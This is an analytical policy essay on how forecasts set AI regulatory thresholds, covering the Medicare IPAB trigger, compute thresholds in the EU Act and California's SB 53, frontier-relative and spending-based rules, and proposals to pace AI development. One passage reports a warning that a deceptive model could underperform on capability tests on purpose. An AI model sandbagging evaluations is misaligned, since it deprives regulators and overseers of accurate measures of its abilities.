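A forecast by the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare triggered the process. Each April he had to compare the expected growth in spending per patient with a target. The growth figure was a five-year average ending two years ahead, so the April 2013 forecast covered 2011 to 2015. If growth was above the target, the board had to propose savings equal to the excess, up to a cap that rose to 1.5%. Growth of 5.0% against a target of 4.6% would have required savings of 0.4% of Medicare spending. The health secretary had to carry out the proposal unless Congress passed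 a different plan that saved as much.

In some ways this was better designed than Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, under which the White House both wrote the budget and forecast whether it met the target. The actuary was a career official whom the agency could dismiss only for good cause. That protection had limits, since in 2003 the head of the agency had threatened to fire an earlier actuary if he gave Congress his high estimate of what a new drug benefit would cost. The five-year average also limited the effect of forecasting errors, because two of the five years were already over when the actuary made the forecast.

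The forecast never set off the trigger. In 2013 the actuary expected growth of 1.15% a year against a target of 3.03%, and later forecasts also stayed below the target. In 2016 Medicare's trustees expected the trigger to first apply in 2017, but a year later they expected it to first apply in 2021. No president ever nominated a member of the board, but in that case the law required the health secretary to write the proposal.

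The law barred courts from reviewing how the secretary carried out a proposal. When opponents challenged the board in advance, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the case was premature because the trigger might never operate. A court could also find a challenge from someone who expects harm from an AI trigger premature until a forecast activates the duty.

Congress had also tried to make the board hard to abolish. The 2010 law allowed a single chance to do so by a special procedure, in 2017, with a three-fifths majority in each house. Congress missed that chance, then repealed the board in an ordinary budget law in February 2018. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that repeal would cost about $17.5 billion over ten years. Hospitals and drug companies had lobbied against the board, and members of both parties disliked letting unelected officials cut payments to doctors.

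The board's history gives no evidence of how effective a well-protected forecast is as a trigger, because no one was ever subject to the result. It does suggest that a legislature may remove an unpopular trigger as its date approaches, however good the forecast is. Developers could push to repeal an AI trigger that added duties, and people who feared the models could push to repeal one that removed duties.

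An older Medicare trigger shows that a forecast can have little effect when it leads only to a recommendation. Under a 2003 law, the President had to send Congress a plan if the programme's trustees warned two years in a row that general taxes would soon pay for more than 45% of its spending. President Bush sent a plan in 2008, but the House of Representatives suspended its own deadline for considering it. Later presidents mostly sent nothing, and the warnings had no further effect.

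### What could reach the EU and Californian thresholds

The table applies these remedies to the decisions that officials and legislators could take on the two thresholds.

| Decision | Who could act against it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Commission changes the 10^25 line | Parliament or Council by objection; they, national governments and some developers in court | A few months to object; years in court |
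| Commission leaves the line alone | EU institutions and governments, in court | No deadline in the Act |
| Commission designates a single model | The developer, in court | Manifest error is hard to prove |
| California's department recommends a new line | The legislature, by ignoring the advice | No binding decision for a court to set aside |
| California's legislature changes the line | The governor by veto; later legislatures | Courts rarely question a legislature's evidence |

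A developer can sue over an EU regulation that changes a compute threshold only if the regulation affects the developer directly and needs no further measures to apply. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, a company with a model just above it would have to notify the Commission without any further decision, so the company could probably sue. It would have about two months. If it missed that deadline, it could still argue that the threshold was unlawful when challenging a later fine.

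If the Commission raised the compute threshold to 10^26, people who fear the newly exempt models would have reason to object. They would find it very hard to show that the change directly affected them, so they would need a national government, Parliament or the Council to sue for them. Courts are therefore more likely to hear claims that a threshold is too strict than claims that it is too lax, and an official who wanted to avoid a lawsuit would lean towards a higher number.

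Leaving a threshold unchanged is almost safe from legal challenge. In 2015 the General Court ruled, in a case that Sweden brought, that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals, but that law had set a deadline of December 2013. The AI Act requires an update only "when necessary", and the Commission would say that it wasn't yet necessary. A government that sued would have to prove otherwise, probably with its own forecast.

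None of the court remedies applies to the California department's forecast, if it makes one. If the department did not file a report by 1 January 2027, somebody could probably ask a state court to order it to file one. But the court could not tell the department what to recommend, and a recommendation does not change anyone's legal duties.

Federal law has the same gap. In *Franklin v Massachusetts* (1992), the state had lost a seat in Congress because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees living abroad. The Supreme Court would not review the count under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the department only reported it to the President, who made the final decision and is not an agency. That reasoning would also have shielded the President's section 1211 reports on computer exports from review under the Act.

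The first versions of SB 53 would have made the forecast open to challenge, because they let the Attorney General adjust the law's coverage by regulation. A California agency that proposes a regulation must list the studies and reports it relies on and show substantial evidence that the change is necessary, and anyone affected can ask a court to strike the regulation down. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly report, which removed this way for companies and others to force the state to defend its numbers.

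## What rules would suit forecasts behind AI thresholds?

Before requiring officials to defend a forecast, a legislature has to decide how much the threshold should depend on one. A fixed number depends heavily on forecasts, much more than a formula tied to the largest training run does.

### Four ways to keep a threshold current

| Design | What officials must forecast | What companies could game | What a developer knows before training | Rules it needs most |
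|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, reviewed on set dates | Size of runs and efficiency until the next change | How they count compute | The exact threshold | Full disclosure list, outside review, yearly scoring |
| Fraction of the largest run | Number of companies near the frontier, for staffing | The size they report for the largest run | The threshold, if the law fixes it when training starts | Audits of reported compute |
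| Forecast endorsed by an independent body | Growth in compute and number of models | The data they supply | The threshold for the coming year | The body's right to refuse in public, scoring of both forecasts |
| Finding from capability tests | When an ability will become dangerous | Which tests they run, and how hard the model tries | Very little | Outside testers, a published error margin |

When a threshold is a fixed number, the forecast behind it has to hold until the next change takes effect. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast efficiency is rising. Heim and Koessler would check at least every couple of months. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows about 1.3-fold in two months and 2.1-fold in six, so more frequent reviews leave less growth to forecast.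 But if officials review every six months and need another five to change the number, each threshold must last up to eleven months, during which the largest run would grow about fourfold.

Companies near a fixed threshold have reason to choose a high or low count of their compute. A developer may have to restart a failed run from a saved copy, or try a training technique that turns out not to help. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the compute in such cases should count, which lawmakers have to decide. Estimates also depend on how busy the chips were. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own language models, gives 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger one, using separate utilisation figures for each training stage. That is about 2.2 times the result of assuming 30% utilisation throughout. The model is far below 10^25 FLOP,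 but a difference that large could decide whether the law applied to a model near the threshold. A regulator can limit this choice by also asking for the peak figure, which assumes that every chip ran at full speed throughout. For the same model it was 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and no correct count of the same chips and hours can exceed it.

A fixed number is easy for a developer to plan around. Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. If a government lowers the threshold, the new number should apply only to runs that start after it takes effect, so that developers keep that certainty.

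A frontier-relative threshold replaces most of the growth forecast with a measurement. Kumar and Manning sketch one that resets every three months. Suppose the largest training run so far on 1 January used 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Until 31 March, the duties would apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of that, 6 × 10^25. If somebody finished a run of 2 × 10^27 in February, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 on 1 April. The law should use the threshold in force when training starts, so that a developer training from February to May knows which number applies.

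Officials would still have to forecast their workload. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year, but past counts varied more. In their data, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A regulator with staff for 15 would have had too little work in 2020 and too much in 2021.

One company could also move a frontier-relative threshold for everybody. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and the five largest runs used 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold would be 6 × 10^26. If the leading developer instead reported 6 × 10^28, the threshold would rise to 6 × 10^27 and the other four models would fall below it. A threshold set at a tenth of the third-largest run would be 2 × 10^26 in both cases. Erben and colleagues mention a similar safeguard, following the growth trend of several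 leading models instead of a single run.

A formula can also keep setting thresholds even when they are no longer very useful. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run, a model as large as today's largest would fall below it in about a year and a half, however dangerous it was. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that companies are reaching the end of scaling up pre-training, which would weaken any rule that relies on such scaling. Heim and Koessler would therefore let regulators change even automatic thresholds, so these need a yearly review too.

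Officials could instead set each year's threshold from a forecast that an independent body has endorsed, so that developers would know it months ahead. The forecast should cover growth in training compute and the number of models above each possible threshold. It should probably leave out efficiency, because published estimates of its yearly growth range from 1.8-fold to sixtyfold and an independent body has no better data. Evidence from budgets favours bodies that make forecasts over bodies that only endorse them, so a legislature that can pay for the staff should let the body publish its own forecasts.

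Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does, and officials can use them without forecasting compute. But officials still have to choose a pass mark, which depends on how soon an ability will become dangerous and how well society will be able to defend itself. Developers can learn the results only during or after training. Heim and Koessler warn that a company or a deceptive model could underperform on purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that if a law applies only to models with known dangerous abilities, developers have a reason not to look for them.

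The remedy is the two-step filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, in which compute determines which developers must test and the test result determines their other duties. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend a similar order for the EU, with costly safety tests only for models that reach a set capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. The regulator should also publish a rule for errors in the test. If a known correction could cut scores by 20%, as METR's did in March 2026, a developer whose corrected score falls just below the pass mark should keep its duties until a second test confirms the result.

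A law aimed at the most advanced models at any time is better off with the formula, if the regulator can audit the largest runs. A law aimed at one danger, such as help with biological weapons, needs tests, with a compute threshold as a first filter. A fixed number makes sense where companies need a stable rule or nobody can check the size of the largest run.

### Regulating companies instead of models

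Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating companies. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States. The only forecast required is the company's own budget for the current year, which it makes anyway.

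They expect legislators to change this number much less often than a compute threshold, because companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. Spending data roughly support this expectation. The capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled in about three years, or 1.6-fold a year. Research budgets growing at that rate would take five years to grow tenfold, compared with a year and a half for training runs growing 4.5-fold a year. Capital spending is only a stand-in for research budgets, which may be growing faster.

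Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that companies are a better target for regulation than models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a rule based on that threshold would have missed it, while a rule covering OpenAI would have applied. Some risks also don't come from any particular model, such as a rival state stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which American law regulates partly by size because financial products change quickly, whereas drugs change slowly enough for regulators to approve them one by one.

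A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, the split would be obvious. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to small companies, and admit they have no very good answer to it. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes $100 million of training compute today would take about $4 million in three years. A company that did nothing else would fall below a spending threshold of $1 billion.

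Lowering the spending threshold reopens the question of where to set it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with two tests, yearly spending of at least $100 million and at least $5 million for one model. The first is a tenth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. Their definition of qualifying research also depends partly on the company's intent, which accountants can't easily check. Combining a compute threshold with a financial one, as SB 53 does with its $500 million revenue test, limits the damage when either number goes out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a mixed trigger as a sensible intermediate step.

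### Proposals to slow development

Around the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two groups then published proposals, and under both, a wrong forecast would have far worse consequences than an unnecessary report to a regulator.

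Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They offer four tentative options:

- a temporary pause on improving the abilities of leading models;
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, which officials would adjust as they measured new models;
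- a rule that companies may automate their own AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months;
- a limit on risk, for example less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by independent assessors.

The option based on compute shares relies on measurement more than forecasting, since officials would tighten or loosen the shares as test scores came in. At the example levels, a company would have only 5% of its compute left for everything else, including training new models. If scores take months to respond to such a limit, officials who wait for them may tighten too much or too little.

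The nine-month delay is simple to check, but how far it holds companies back depends on the speed of AI progress. If METR's time horizon doubles every 196 days, the newest model in existence could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the newest model allowed for research could. If it doubles every 89 days, the gap is about 8.5 times. If officials chose nine months expecting the slower trend and the faster one held, the delay would hold companies back much more than they intended.

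Nobody can score forecasts of existential risk in the usual way, because the event would happen at most once. The risk allowed under a limit also adds up quickly. A company that ran a 1% risk each month would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and five such companies, if their risks were independent, about 45%. Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best option in principle, but concede that it is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because risk assessment is subjective. A regulator could at least score the assessors on related predictions, such as which dangerous tasks the next model will complete.

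Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are more doubtful about slowing down at all. The lead writers work at the Institute for Progress, an American policy group. If slowing became necessary, they would want officials to first set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, then encourage companies that cross one to move resources to safer work or to spreading existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm, so they recommend only preparations that meet five conditions. One is that a policy should have little downside, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.

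That condition is a good one, because a policy that meets it can succeed even if the forecast is wrong, but a pause can't meet it. The earlier rule for safety margins is also hard to use when the stakes are this high. If failing to slow down in time is 100 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, an official should plan for the 99th percentile of her forecast of AI progress, which nobody has enough data to estimate. For measures as drastic as a pause, officials should use forecasts to decide when to prepare and test results to decide when to act.

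Both uses need better data from companies. Fist and colleagues want developers to publish more about the causes of AI progress, partly so that outsiders can make projections, but oppose requiring this by law. Companies stopped publishing such details for commercial reasons, so appealing to industry norms may achieve little. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give officials some information by requiring periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally.

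American officials may already be applying a capability threshold without written rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of leading models based on "unspecified criteria". If that is right, companies can't tell which abilities will stop a release, and outsiders can't judge whether the officials' expectations were sound.

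### An invented case: from 10^25 to 10^26

This case is invented except for the comparison with Kumar and Manning. A country applies extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP so that its AI agency can watch the most advanced ones. Developers report their training compute in confidence, and the agency has enough staff to follow 60 models. Early in 2027 the agency considers raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended for the EU, because it expects the current threshold to cover too many older models.

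| Date | Step | What the agency publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Closes its data | 30 models between 10^25 and 10^26, 20 above 10^26 |
| 1 March | Issues the draft | Proposal, forecast, code, safety margin |
| 1 March to 12 April | Takes comments while reviewers work | Comments, reviewers' names and report |
| 17 May | Decides | Corrected forecast, replies, reasons |
| 1 July | Applies the new threshold | Final rule |
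| 1 March 2028 | Scores the forecast | Count for the end of 2027 |

The draft forecast for the end of 2027 has a median of 110 models above 10^25 and 50 above 10^26, with a 90% range of 36 to 70 for 10^26. The agency's stated safety margin allows at most a one-in-five chance of having more models than its staff can follow. At 10^26, the chance of exceeding the 60 models they can follow is about 19%, so the agency proposes 10^26 as the threshold.

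A university group runs the code and finds that it counts refined versions of a model as new models. Correcting this lowers the medians to 100 and 42. The outside reviewers object that the agency treated the share of compute used for training as certain. Allowing for uncertainty in that share widens the range for 10^26 to between 22 and 80. The two corrections nearly cancel out in their effect on the chance of more than 60 models, which is now about 18%. The agency publishes the corrected forecast and keeps its proposal.

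The agency explains that if it had ignored the margin and aimed for a median of exactly 60 models, the threshold would have been about 4 × 10^25, and the staff would have had about an even chance of being overloaded. It also says its medians differ from Kumar and Manning's 117 and 47 for the same date because theirs cover models worldwide, some of which are not on sale in this country.

A public health group objects that about 58 models would be exempt from the extra duties by the end of the year, and that one of them might help somebody make a pathogen. The workload forecast can't be used to answer this objection. The agency responds by keeping a short notification duty for models between 10^25 and 10^26, adding two cheap screening tests, and keeping its power to apply the full duties to any model that shows a dangerous ability.

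On 1 March 2028 the agency publishes the number of models above 10^26. If it is 70, the outcome is inside the forecast range and the method needs no review, but the agency has ten more models than its staff can follow and must hire staff or reconsider the threshold. If it is 90, the outcome is outside the range, and a second miss within three years would send the method to outside review. The notifications also show how many models exceeded the old threshold. If only 55 did, the staff could have followed them all, and the new threshold would lapse after six months unless the agency readopted it with new reasons.

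### Is five months too slow?

The agency's procedure takes five months from the data to the new threshold. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, it would nearly double in that time. In the EU, Parliament and the Council would then have three to six months to object. Critics could fairly say that a threshold adopted this way is always late.

The EU's delay so far has had little to do with checking forecasts, because no rule required any check. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief national governments that September on plans to update the threshold. More than eight months later, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. A fixed date for a decision would probably have saved more time than a shorter procedure.

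A regulator still needs a faster procedure for sudden changes. The law could let it move a threshold by up to a factor of ten on two weeks' notice, after publishing a median forecast, a range and its main reasons. The change would expire after six months unless the regulator had completed the full procedure. Suppose a new training method appears in September 2027 and lets developers match a 10^26 FLOP model using 10^25 FLOP. The regulator could lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and begin the full procedure on 1 October, then finish by 1 March, a month before the interim change expired.

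A tenfold limit is more than enough if efficiency triples each year, since compute needs would fall only 1.7-fold in six months. At the highest published estimate, sixtyfold a year, they would fall 7.7-fold, and the agency would have used most of the limit by the time the interim change ended. If one model gained a dangerous ability within weeks, the agency would do better to apply the duties directly to that model than to change the threshold for everyone.

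Temporary rules also tend to last. The 11-hour driving limit for American truckers, which an interim rule reinstated in 2007, still applies. An interim AI threshold should therefore expire automatically by law, and the law should bar the agency from replacing it with another interim change that has the same effect.

Letting an interim change expire can't undo all its effects. If an interim increase exempted a model and its developer published the weights, restoring the old threshold six months later would not get them back. Quick increases should therefore suspend only duties that a company can still carry out later, such as filing documents, and leave security and pre-release testing in place. Quick decreases are easier to reverse, though small companies may spend money on compliance that they can't recover. With those limits, an interim power answers most of the objection about speed, but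 companies that want a stable rule could face two changes in half a year.

### Who gets heard?

Large companies can pay people to read a draft forecast, rerun its code and write long comments. A start-up or a university group often can't. If the agency weighs comments by their number or length, the threshold may drift towards what the largest companies want.

It isn't obvious what they would want, though. In the invented case, the largest developers have models well above 10^26, so they owe the extra duties whichever threshold the agency chooses. Smaller companies with models between the two thresholds would gain most from the higher one. A large developer might even prefer the lower threshold because it burdens competitors. Governments can also argue for the interests of smaller companies. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher EU threshold to reduce the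 burden on local companies.

An agency can reduce large companies' advantage by doing the expensive analysis itself. If it publishes the effect of changing each assumption, a small company can object to an assumption without hiring a statistician. The agency can also ask companies of different sizes and independent researchers a few specific questions, and publish each commenter's interests. In the invented case, the university group's comment was useful because the code was public and the error was easy to demonstrate. A formula or a spending threshold would need fewer consultations, but large companies would then focus on influencing the original law, which is harder to change later.

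### Can officials regulate on forecasts this uncertain?

Published estimates of efficiency gains differ so much that an official could use them to justify almost any threshold. This is a sound objection to rules that take effect or lapse when such a forecast crosses a set value. It is a weaker objection to publishing the forecasts behind fixed thresholds, because those thresholds already depend on expectations about future models.

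An uncertain forecast can still be enough for a decision if nearly all of its range supports the same choice. In the invented case, the forecast for models above the old threshold had a median of 100. If its range was as wide in proportion as the other one, it ran from about 52 to 190. But the chance that the count would exceed 60 was still about 90%, so the agency could be fairly confident that keeping 10^25 would overload its staff. It could not have used the same forecast to determine whether 9 × 10^25 was better than 10^26.

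If a forecast's range includes outcomes that would call for opposite decisions, the agency should say so and leave the threshold alone, unless the law names a different default. The legislature should choose that default in advance, because the choice determines who bears the risk of a mistake. If the default is to keep the threshold where it is, companies may carry needless duties as training runs grow, and the public may face capable models that fall below the threshold as efficiency improves. An agency that reviewed the threshold twice a year would at least have to disclose every six months that it still couldn't tell whether to raise or lower it.
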